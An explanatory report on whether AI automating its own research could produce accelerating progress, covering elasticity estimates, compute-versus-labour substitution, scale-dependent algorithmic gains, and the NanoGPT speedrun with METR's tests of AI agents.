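Eth and Davidson draw AI progress as a diagram in which arrows connect each input to what it helps produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose 1% more algorithmic efficiency makes models 2% more capable, and 1% more capability makes algorithms improve 0.3% faster. The loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

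In a shorter loop, efficiency directly affects its own improvement, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. If this loop's strength is 0.3, the total is 0.9. A 1% rise in efficiency then speeds up improvement by only 0.9%, so the percentage growth rate falls unless someone adds researchers or chips. If AI became more helpful in research and the 0.3 in the longer loop rose to 0.4, the total would be 1.1 and the acceleration would sustain itself.

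Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into a single quantity, research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and so have the staff and chips of the leading companies, which makes r about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Judging by past models, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, each doubling of efficiency must double research effort for the next doubling to come as quickly as the last. A gain of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which is about 15% per point.

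The estimate of how much each index point has actually raised productivity is very rough. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 together with Claude Code, a coding agent. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, and one found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey in Anthropic's report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. If there was no gain at the start, a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

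Cunningham and colleagues believe that the fourfold figure is too high. Research also needs computing power, so a gain in staff productivity raises research effort by a smaller proportion. Both corrections would lower the 9%. But the 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect recent points to have been worth more than early ones. The calculation is decent evidence that the loop fell short on average since coding agents appeared, but much weaker evidence about the latest models.

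The 15% threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate by Anson Ho that efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. If that figure replaces the threefold one, r rises to 2.1, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the reported 9% is enough to meet it. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If that made total effort grow faster without a matching gain in efficiency, r is lower and the threshold is above 15%.

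### Narrow and broad capabilities

The index treats ability as one number, although the loop uses only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which feed back into the loop by helping AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. AI could get faster and faster at optimising training code while its usefulness to a hospital or a construction firm improved at the old pace.

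They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because a computer can check whether a program runs faster or a proof holds. AI could then solve long-standing problems in mathematics while progress in messier fields stays slow. This split is simplified, since gains in one field could spread to others. For example, an AI system trying only to raise a benchmark score might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

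Ord reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that even unlimited computational efficiency might not produce a system that excels at tasks whose answers can't be scored automatically. He adds that models such as Eth and Davidson's describe a "labour explosion", in which AI workers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards these models as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on improving its own intelligence.

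The loop could also stall within AI research itself, if AI can improve only some of the algorithms. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI knows how to improve only one of them. Reducing that process's compute use tenfold lowers the total from 100 to 55. Reducing it a hundredfold lowers the total to 50.5, and no further improvement can push it below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. For a while, it would look just like a self-sustaining one. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, it can at most become twice as efficient.

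### More tasks and cheaper work

Tadepalli instead divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks. If a model writes better code with the same compute, that counts as a gain in efficiency because AI could already do the task. He estimates a separate version of r for each, and progress accelerates only if both exceed 1.

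The estimate for efficiency resembles Eth and Davidson's but mainly concerns the cost of running models rather than training them. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of these growth rates is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At that ratio, each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep up the pace of progress.

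The share of tasks is harder to estimate, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli estimates it using the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more compute. He infers from the lengths of the tasks in METR's test that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that until then only humans could do.

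As the human-only share shrinks, the ceiling that human work imposes on research rises. On these numbers, it rises about 11-fold with each doubling of research effort, which corresponds to capability returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). That estimate uses his preferred inputs. When he varies the inputs over their plausible ranges, the median is only 2.01.

This part of the calculation depends heavily on METR's test. It assumes that 96 software and research tasks represent AI research well, and that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, though by METR's definition a model fails half the tasks at the horizon itself. Tadepalli points out that the horizon grows at the same rate if the required success rate is 80%, which answers the objection about which success rate to use. That doesn't help if the work that is hard to automate, such as choosing which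 problem to work on, is hard for reasons other than its length.

To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the inputs for each at random from those ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In 37% only the share of tasks grew fast enough, in 7% only efficiency did, and in the other 7% neither did. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose, and his model leaves out experiment compute.

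He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the exact growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 11% for the growth of research staff and 2% or less for each of the other inputs. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

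Tadepalli combined four sources to estimate the growth rate of efficiency. Dividing each source's rate by the same growth rate of research staff shows how much the result depends on which source is used.

| Evidence | Growth in efficiency per year | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
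| Compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model improvements that work equally well at any scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The last row comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more in larger training runs contributed a factor of about 2,700, leaving about 2.6 for everything else. If this is right, much of the apparent progress in software depended on growing computing power, which the software loop does not have.

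Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which the size of the training run limits how much better algorithms can help. Once computing power stops growing, ability stops growing too, however good the algorithms become. They also offer a more hopeful explanation, that companies looked for algorithms suited to large training runs because they had ever more chips to use. With a fixed stock of chips, companies would look for other kinds of algorithms, though nobody knows how many there are to find.

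### What a three-month round does

All of these calculations assume that each improvement contributes to the next one immediately. Ord objects that the growth to infinity predicted by some of them depends on this assumption, because the rounds of improvement must shrink towards zero quickly enough. Rounds of 1 month, 1/2 month, 1/4 month, 1/8 month and so on add up to two months, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. Rounds of 1 month, 1/2 month, 1/3 month, 1/4 month and so on also keep getting shorter, but their sum grows without limit. With rounds like these, ability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain per round.

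Eth and Davidson's toy model can show the difference. This example uses the accelerating version, in which the doublings require 2, 3, 4.5 papers and so on, but assumes that the lab can use new findings only once every three months, when it finishes training a new model. The table gives the number of artificial researchers at work.

| Months since the start | Findings used at once | Findings used every three months |
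|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 16 | 4 |
| 9 | no finite number | 16 |
| 12 | – | 128 |
| 15 | – | 2,048 |
| 18 | – | 262,144 |

With the delay, the number of researchers no longer becomes infinite at month 8. The lab has 128 researchers after a year, and the number stays finite at any later date. But growth is still faster than exponential, and the delay gives the rest of the world some extra months rather than years.

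Those later rows also assume that a single new model can incorporate any number of improvements. In the last three months, the workforce grows 128-fold in one step. If each round could deliver at most one doubling, growth would settle at a constant exponential rate of 16-fold a year. For comparison, efficiency that doubles every six months grows fourfold a year.

Eth and Davidson considered training time as an obstacle and suggested that labs could use better algorithms to shorten their training runs. However, any part of a gain in training efficiency that a lab uses to shorten a run is unavailable for making the model stronger. Ord expects the length of a round to reach some minimum in any case.

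He also doubts that a measurement taken today can settle whether growth will become infinite, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. Returns that are weak now could become strong later, or the reverse. An elasticity above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, but not very strong evidence. This objection doesn't apply to the weaker claim in Cunningham and colleagues, because they define self-sustaining acceleration as a condition that can be temporary.

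### Adding chips and money

In reality the stock of chips grows every year as AI companies buy more, partly with money that AI earns. In *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues (2026) developed a general condition for acceleration when several inputs grow together and contribute to one another. Under this condition, feedback loops that would each slow down alone can accelerate in combination.

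Suppose that 1% more software efficiency speeds up software progress by 0.6% and the growth of the chip stock by 0.5%, and that 1% more chips speeds up both by 0.5%. With either input held fixed, the other slows down. Now let efficiency rise by 1% and the chip stock by 0.9%. Software progress speeds up by 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05%, and additions to the chip stock by 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95%. In each case the rate of increase has risen by slightly more than the quantity itself, so both accelerate. (Mathematically, the largest eigenvalue of the table of these four numbers has to exceed 1. Here it is 1.05.)

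Cunningham and colleagues apply this condition to AI. More capable models earn more money, which pays for larger training runs, more data, more experiments and more AI researchers. They have not yet estimated how strong these economic loops are, but their other numbers allow a rough guess at the strength required. With each index point worth 9% more research effort, the software loop has a strength of a little under 0.6. Larger training runs alone would add enough for progress to accelerate if each point also raised the computing budget by 6 or 7%. If a point raised that budget by more than 15%, progress would accelerate even without better algorithms.

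It is unclear whether AI meets the lower figure, and there is little sign of it across the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The revenue of AI companies, by contrast, has roughly tripled each year. But most of the money they spend comes from investors, who decide how much to put in based on what they expect AI to earn later. A single company can also grow much faster than the economy for a while, but the size of the economy eventually limits the growth of the whole industry.

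These loops are also slower than the software loop because they require building data centres and making chips. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Economic feedback therefore makes an eventual acceleration more likely, but it is unlikely to produce one that takes only months.

### Why the models disagree

The estimates of r differ less than the verdicts suggest. Davidson and Houlden put it at 1.2, Tadepalli at 1.07 for efficiency, and Cunningham and colleagues at 1. All of them divide a fairly similar rate of progress by a fairly similar growth in effort. The verdicts differ mostly because of how much of the research AI does. Under full automation, self-sustaining acceleration depends on whether r exceeds 1, so Cunningham and colleagues' value would put a fully automated loop right on the border. Their loop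 falls short today because only part of each gain in AI returns to research. One can therefore consistently believe that there is no self-sustaining acceleration now and that there may be once AI can do the rest of the work.

Tadepalli finds that progress could accelerate without full automation, but only by assuming that the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking at a constant rate forever. If the last few per cent of tasks are much harder to automate than the earlier ones, his capability condition eventually fails.

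The most questionable assumption behind nearly all the estimates of r is that returns measured while companies were adding both researchers and chips would also apply to AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips. The estimates are too high for that case if new ideas still require experiments as large as before, or if the benefits of algorithms appear only at larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe Whitfill and Wu's findings on how far research labour can replace experiments as inconclusive.

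The estimates may also be too low, because these models leave out AI that is better than any human at deciding what to try next, except where they treat a gain in ability as equivalent to more copies. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model omits an explosion driven by such superhuman research judgement. A researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them, which would ease the shortage that makes the software loop doubtful.

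Cunningham and colleagues suggest a direct test: a company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experiment compute and compare what they achieve. Because this would be expensive, they also propose that companies ask their research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

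## Whitfill and Wu's test of whether research labour can replace experiments

The estimates of r in the previous section come from years in which AI companies were adding chips as well as researchers. A software loop would add only researchers, though possibly a great many. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the calculation assumes that expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as today's models.

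Most of these researchers would want to test their ideas, and testing a training method requires training a model. If a company replaced 5,000 human researchers with 20 million artificial ones but kept the same stock of chips, each researcher would have 1/4,000 as much computing power for experiments. Sceptics of the software loop expect that nearly all of the new researchers would be waiting for chips, so the company would find out what works hardly any faster than before.

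### How much computing power goes to experiments

AI companies already spend far more on finding out what to train than on final training runs, which produce the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Just under 10% of it paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

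The remainder paid for experiments, but also for generating training data and training models that the companies never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them, so experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the money. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion in 2024 on running its models. Even with that included, research other than final runs took up about two thirds of the company's computing budget.

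These budgets have grown quickly. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2025 at $9 billion. It reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 total. Companies evidently think experiments are worth paying for, but it is much harder to say how much progress they would lose if the supply of chips stopped growing while the supply of researchers kept growing.

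### What σ decides

The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first attempt to measure it at leading AI companies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine labour L and experiment compute K into research effort F with a standard formula in which σ is constant, known as CES:

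F = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ · L^(1−γ).

Take equal weights (γ = 0.5) and start with K = L = 1, so that F is also 1. Now multiply labour by 100 and leave compute as it is. With σ = 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and

F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98

With σ = 2, the exponent is 1/2, and

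F = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² = 30.25

The same 100-fold increase in labour therefore doubles research effort in one case and multiplies it by 30 in the other.

| Increase in labour, compute fixed | Effort with σ = 0.5 | Effort with σ = 1 | Effort with σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000-fold | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

With σ = 0.5, the first tenfold increase in the workforce brings most of the possible gain, and effort cannot exceed 2 however large the workforce grows.

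Whitfill and Wu put this formula into the research equation and assume that AI does all the labour and the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, labour can make up for the missing compute, and progress accelerates when r exceeds 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1−γ). With equal weights this is 2, which is above the highest central value in the previous section's table of published estimates (1.89). If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then produce an explosion without AI.

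### How prices reveal σ

Nobody has watched a laboratory multiply its researchers by 100 on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu instead infer σ from how companies responded when the price of compute changed relative to wages. A company that wants a certain amount of research at the lowest cost will shift towards whichever input becomes cheaper, and σ determines how far it shifts:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + a constant

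where w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to labour. With σ = 2, the company uses four times as much compute per employee, so it spends twice as much on compute relative to wages. With σ = 0.5, it uses only 1.4 times as much, and its spending on compute relative to wages falls by about 30%. The slope of the relationship between prices and compute per employee is therefore an estimate of σ.

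Whitfill and Wu gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The data has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and 11 are for DeepMind. The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and the companies responded by using far more compute per employee. The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. At that value, with equal weights on labour and compute, 100 times more labour gives about 35 times more effort if compute stays fixed.

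Whitfill and Wu then changed how they measured experiments. The baseline counts compute in calculations, but researchers may instead need a number of experiments close in size to the largest training run, and each of those uses more compute as frontier models grow. They therefore divided experiment compute by training compute and estimated σ again, getting −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

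The result reverses because the new assumption changes which input became cheaper. Suppose that over several years wages stay the same, the price of a calculation falls tenfold, and the largest training run grows 100-fold. An experiment of frontier size then costs ten times as much. Suppose also that the company's spending on compute has doubled relative to its spending on wages. The same company accounts then give two different estimates of σ. The company uses 20 times as many calculations per employee after a tenfold fall in their price, which gives a σ of 1.3. It also runs only a fifth as many frontier-sized experiments per employee after a tenfold rise in their price, which gives a σ of 0.7.

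### Weaknesses in the data

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ, counting calculations | σ, counting frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case, but the last row, which prices compute differently, is an exception. Its estimate of σ is 0.89, which is below 1 by only about one standard error, so under that pricing the data no longer show whether labour and compute are substitutes.

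The figures for experiment compute are the weakest part of the data, because companies rarely publish them. Whitfill and Wu started from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Later work by Cheryl Wu and Denain instead puts OpenAI's spending on other research at about nine times its spending on final training runs. Much of the compute that the press report counted as training apparently went to something else.

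Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the real ratio stayed the same throughout, since the error would only change the constant in the equation. If the real ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu warn that the version with frontier-sized experiments could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio implies that every company could always run the same number of these experiments.

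The version that controls for training compute has another problem. Experiment compute is always a third of training compute in these data, so once training compute is held fixed, only the number of employees is left to explain. A σ near zero then just means that, for a given size of training run, staff numbers hardly responded to the price of labour relative to compute. Fast-growing companies with eager investors might hire that way for many reasons.

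This also weakens Whitfill and Wu's argument for the pessimistic version. They reason that if the baseline were right, controlling for training compute shouldn't change its estimate. But the control is, by construction, part of what the regression is meant to explain, so the estimate could change even if the baseline were right.

The other inputs also involve guesswork. The staff numbers do not separate researchers from people in sales or operations, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and websites where employees report their pay. Whitfill and Wu also treat all labour as the same, so their σ does not cover researchers who think faster or choose better experiments than any human. The estimates are weak evidence for either answer, but they do show that the answer depends heavily on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models.

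### Ways around the queue

Researchers could run smaller experiments. If a run a thousandth the size of the frontier run is informative enough, the same chips allow 1,000 times as many. Whitfill and Wu allow for this, but point out that a constant saving doesn't change σ or the condition for an explosion. In the example with σ = 0.5, ten times as many useful experiments would raise the ceiling on effort from 2 to 20, but this gain would come only once. For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Chan and colleagues think that more research could plausibly improve such predictions, and that some software advances may need no experiments.

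More efficient software could also help. If software becomes twice as efficient at everything, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers and twice as many experiments of a given size. Labour and experiments then grow at the same rate, and r > 1 is enough for acceleration even if σ is below 1. This no longer holds if the company uses the gain to train a stronger frontier model and its experiments have to get larger to match. The company could avoid that for a while by keeping its best model at the same level of ability and reducing the computing power needed to run it. It could then run a growing number of artificial researchers, but they would be no more capable than before.

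The remaining way is to choose experiments better, and there is now some direct evidence on this. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. The model under test only decides what to try next. A separate AI agent, the same in every run, writes the code and runs the experiments, so that coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computation on a single H100, a chip made for AI work. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, had at least two of them attempt each of the eight tasks under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt as the standard. A model that needs 20 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 40 has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

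The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. On these tasks, replacing the expert with the model had about the same effect as making the chip 2.3 times as fast. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Recent models therefore reach the expert's level much sooner, but the quality of their final results relative to the expert's has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

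When Jaffe and Sherburn put the recent trend into the AI Futures Model, an existing model for forecasting AI progress, the probability of a runaway acceleration from better research taste alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive, and it assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue.

The experiment shows that better judgement can replace some compute. But a factor of two is small compared with the thousands-fold growth in the number of researchers that the software loop might bring. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for their quick feedback and easily checked answers. The multiplier also describes one researcher running experiments one at a time, so it reveals little about how millions of copies would share a data centre.

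### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones if the best ideas only help at large scale. Most of the past gains that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could account for in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* came from such ideas. The revised version of their paper lowers the total gain from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold, but two changes that help more in larger training runs still contribute a factor of about 1,300, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

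The larger of the two was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of both. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy standard and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If this trend is extrapolated to the computing budget typical of notable models in 2023, the transformer would need 352 times less.

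The other change, which accounted for a factor of 3.7, was a correction to how developers divided compute between a larger model and more training data. It shows how small experiments can mislead. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended a rule that put too little compute into data. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments. The rule worked well enough at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but it wasted more and more compute as training runs grew.

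A company with a fixed stock of chips would miss such gains and might also overlook good new ideas, which can seem unremarkable in a small-scale test. Gundlach and colleagues even raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse and large ones better.

Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage by comparing models of several sizes and extrapolating the trend. None of the models had more than 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is tiny by today's standards. The factor of 352 depends on that extrapolation being sound, and if it is, small experiments can reveal gains that depend on scale. But Gundlach and colleagues knew in advance which design had won. Automated researchers would have to pick out the next such design from many candidates that look equally ordinary when small.

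The reconstruction also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. They did not run experiments on training data either, although better data may explain some of the difference between their total and the 22,000-fold gain in an earlier estimate.

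### Experiments that could settle the question

The most direct test is still the randomised one described at the end of the previous section. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making it cheaper by replacing human labour with AI labour. An experimenter can easily change the number of AI agents or the time they have to think, and can repeat the same project many times. Trying several combinations would show whether extra labour stops helping once it outgrows the compute, as it would if σ were below 1.

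Some of the tools for this exist. *RSIGym* (2026) presents a test environment in which an AI agent does research on a budget. The agent has to decide how to divide the money among generating data, training candidate models and evaluating them. The experimenter can change the budget and keep everything else the same.

An early result shows how such a test might mislead. In *ResearchGym* (2026), AI agents made most of their gains early and typically stopped improving after about nine hours. They spent much of the remaining budget on debugging, retries and experiments similar to ones they had already run. More compute would not have helped these agents much, because they were losing track of long tasks. Better agents could use a larger budget, so a shortage of compute may become noticeable only as agents improve.

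Tests on small budgets also don't show whether experiments have to grow with frontier models. To find out, a company would have to check how many findings from small runs hold up in a full-sized one. Only the few companies that can afford frontier training runs can do this.

### Training data as a second limit

AI research also uses up data. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have worked around this limit by training models on their own attempts that pass an automatic check. AI research is fairly well suited to the same approach, because an agent can change a training method and measure the result. In fields such as biology, feedback from the real world is slower and more expensive.

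*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes a disagreement between Tom Davidson and Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI. Davidson expects automated researchers to quickly find methods that learn from far less data, since a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Reed objects that much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet, because nobody has written down many of the skills involved in AI research, such as coordinating dozens of projects or running a huge computing cluster. Recording experts at work would take months, and he expects the first attempt to fail. He thinks such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

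Generating data also takes chips. By some guesses, it uses around 20% of AI companies' computing power, so a company that generates more of its own training data has less left for experiments.

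## The NanoGPT speedrun: how fast one training recipe has improved

AI companies rarely publish how much work a better training method took, or how many attempts failed. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that the researcher Keller Jordan hosts online, provides some of this information. A full test run takes minutes, so contestants can try many ideas without many chips.

Jordan's *modded-nanogpt* is a contest to train a model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on one machine with eight H100 chips. The model is the same size as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The text comes from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not train on. At 3.28, the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely next tokens (e^3.28 ≈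 27).

Contestants can change the model's design, the training method and the code, and they publish the code behind each record for others to build on. The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. By April 2026, 82 records had brought the time below 90 seconds, a 33-fold speed-up.

### Where the speed came from

One of the most important changes was Muon, a new optimizer that set the third record. An optimizer decides how to adjust a model's weights after each batch of text. The raw adjustment to a weight matrix is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the others, so the model learns mostly along the strong ones. Muon evens them out by repeatedly applying a polynomial. In one common version, each pass changes the strength x of a direction to

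3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

After three passes, strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.75 and 0.71. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, later adopted Muon.

Record 12's 30% speed-up came from FlexAttention, a newly released tool in the programming library PyTorch. Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, and comparing every pair of tokens takes a lot of computation. FlexAttention lets programmers specify which pairs to compare and efficiently skip the rest. Later contestants varied how far back attention reaches during training. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates that such changes saved about four seconds in 2025.

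Record 62 added a lookup table with learned information about pairs of neighbouring tokens. There are too many possible pairs to store separately, so a hash function assigns them to fewer entries, and some pairs share an entry.

METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing ideas made it another 3 times faster, and new inventions another 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these factors give roughly the total speedup. Contestants mostly caught up with published research at first and only gradually turned to new ideas. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions.

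### What a one per cent gain costs

METR (2026) later estimated how much human work went into the records. Two of the most successful contestants described the time they had spent on six of them.

| Record | Reduction in training time | Hours of work | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
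| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |

Together, the six records took 142 hours of work and cut training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours of work behind every record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates were too low for the six records with reported hours, so METR raised every estimate by 58%. The result was about 16 hours per 1% for records since early 2025. At a wage of $150 an hour, METR rounds the cost to $2,500 per 1%.

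Contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The contestant behind record 34 spent about 20 of the 25 hours exploring before finding the idea that worked. The inventor of record 58 tried some 30 ideas over three days at Christmas, most of them without success. Chips cost each contestant only $3,000 to $4,000 across all their records, and one contestant told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

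METR estimates that the whole contest took 1,650 hours of work, or about $250,000. This is probably too low, because it leaves out the work behind the papers that contestants drew on, and one contestant alone spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas.

### Whether gains became more expensive

The pace of the contest has slowed considerably, as the dates of a few records show.

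| Period | Best training time | Time to halve it at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| May to November 2024 | 45 to 5 minutes | about 2 months |
| November 2024 to March 2026 | 5 minutes to 86 seconds | about 9 months |
| March to June 2026 | 86 to 77 seconds | about 20 months |

The last row covers only three months, so its figure is rough. The table also can't show whether progress slowed because ideas got harder to find or because people spent less time looking.

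METR's estimates of effort separate the two better. A 1% gain cost roughly $200 until about record 19, in January 2025. Since then it has cost about $2,500, with no upward trend, even though training has become more than twice as fast. This would put β in the research equation close to zero, meaning that ideas were not getting harder to find. METR found this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

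The jump from $200 to $2,500 is partly an accounting effect, because other researchers had already paid for most of the ideas in the early records. This makes it difficult to calculate r, the returns to research. METR estimates that total spending rose from about $50,000 to $250,000 after record 19, or 2.3 doublings, while speed doubled 1.2 times, which gives an r of about 0.5. But if the early progress had cost $200,000 once outside research is included, total spending would have doubled only once, to $400,000, and r would be 1.2. The contest is therefore compatible with an r above or below 1, even though it is unusually well documented.

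### AI systems in the contest

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), the first systematic test of AI agents on the speedrun, covers only improvements that people had already made. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent starts with the code of one record and tries to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. Some versions include hints, ranging from pseudocode to a description like those in research papers. The best agents recovered less than half of the human speed-up.

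METR's 2026 trial instead tested whether six AI models could find new improvements. Each started from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds to train. They could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including chip costs, and had 32 H100s for experiments. METR then reran their apparent improvements many times, because training times and losses vary by chance.

The apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. At METR's rate for humans, $10,000 of work would have made training about 4% faster.

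On small budgets, the better models were cheaper than people. METR calls the budget at which a model and a person achieve the same gain the "expenditure horizon", and estimates it at $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon is $120 if a person needs $1,000 for a 1% gain, and $14,400 if a person needs $10,000. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of most runs' costs, so a more economical setup could have made the agents cheaper, but METR doubts that it would have increased their largest gains.

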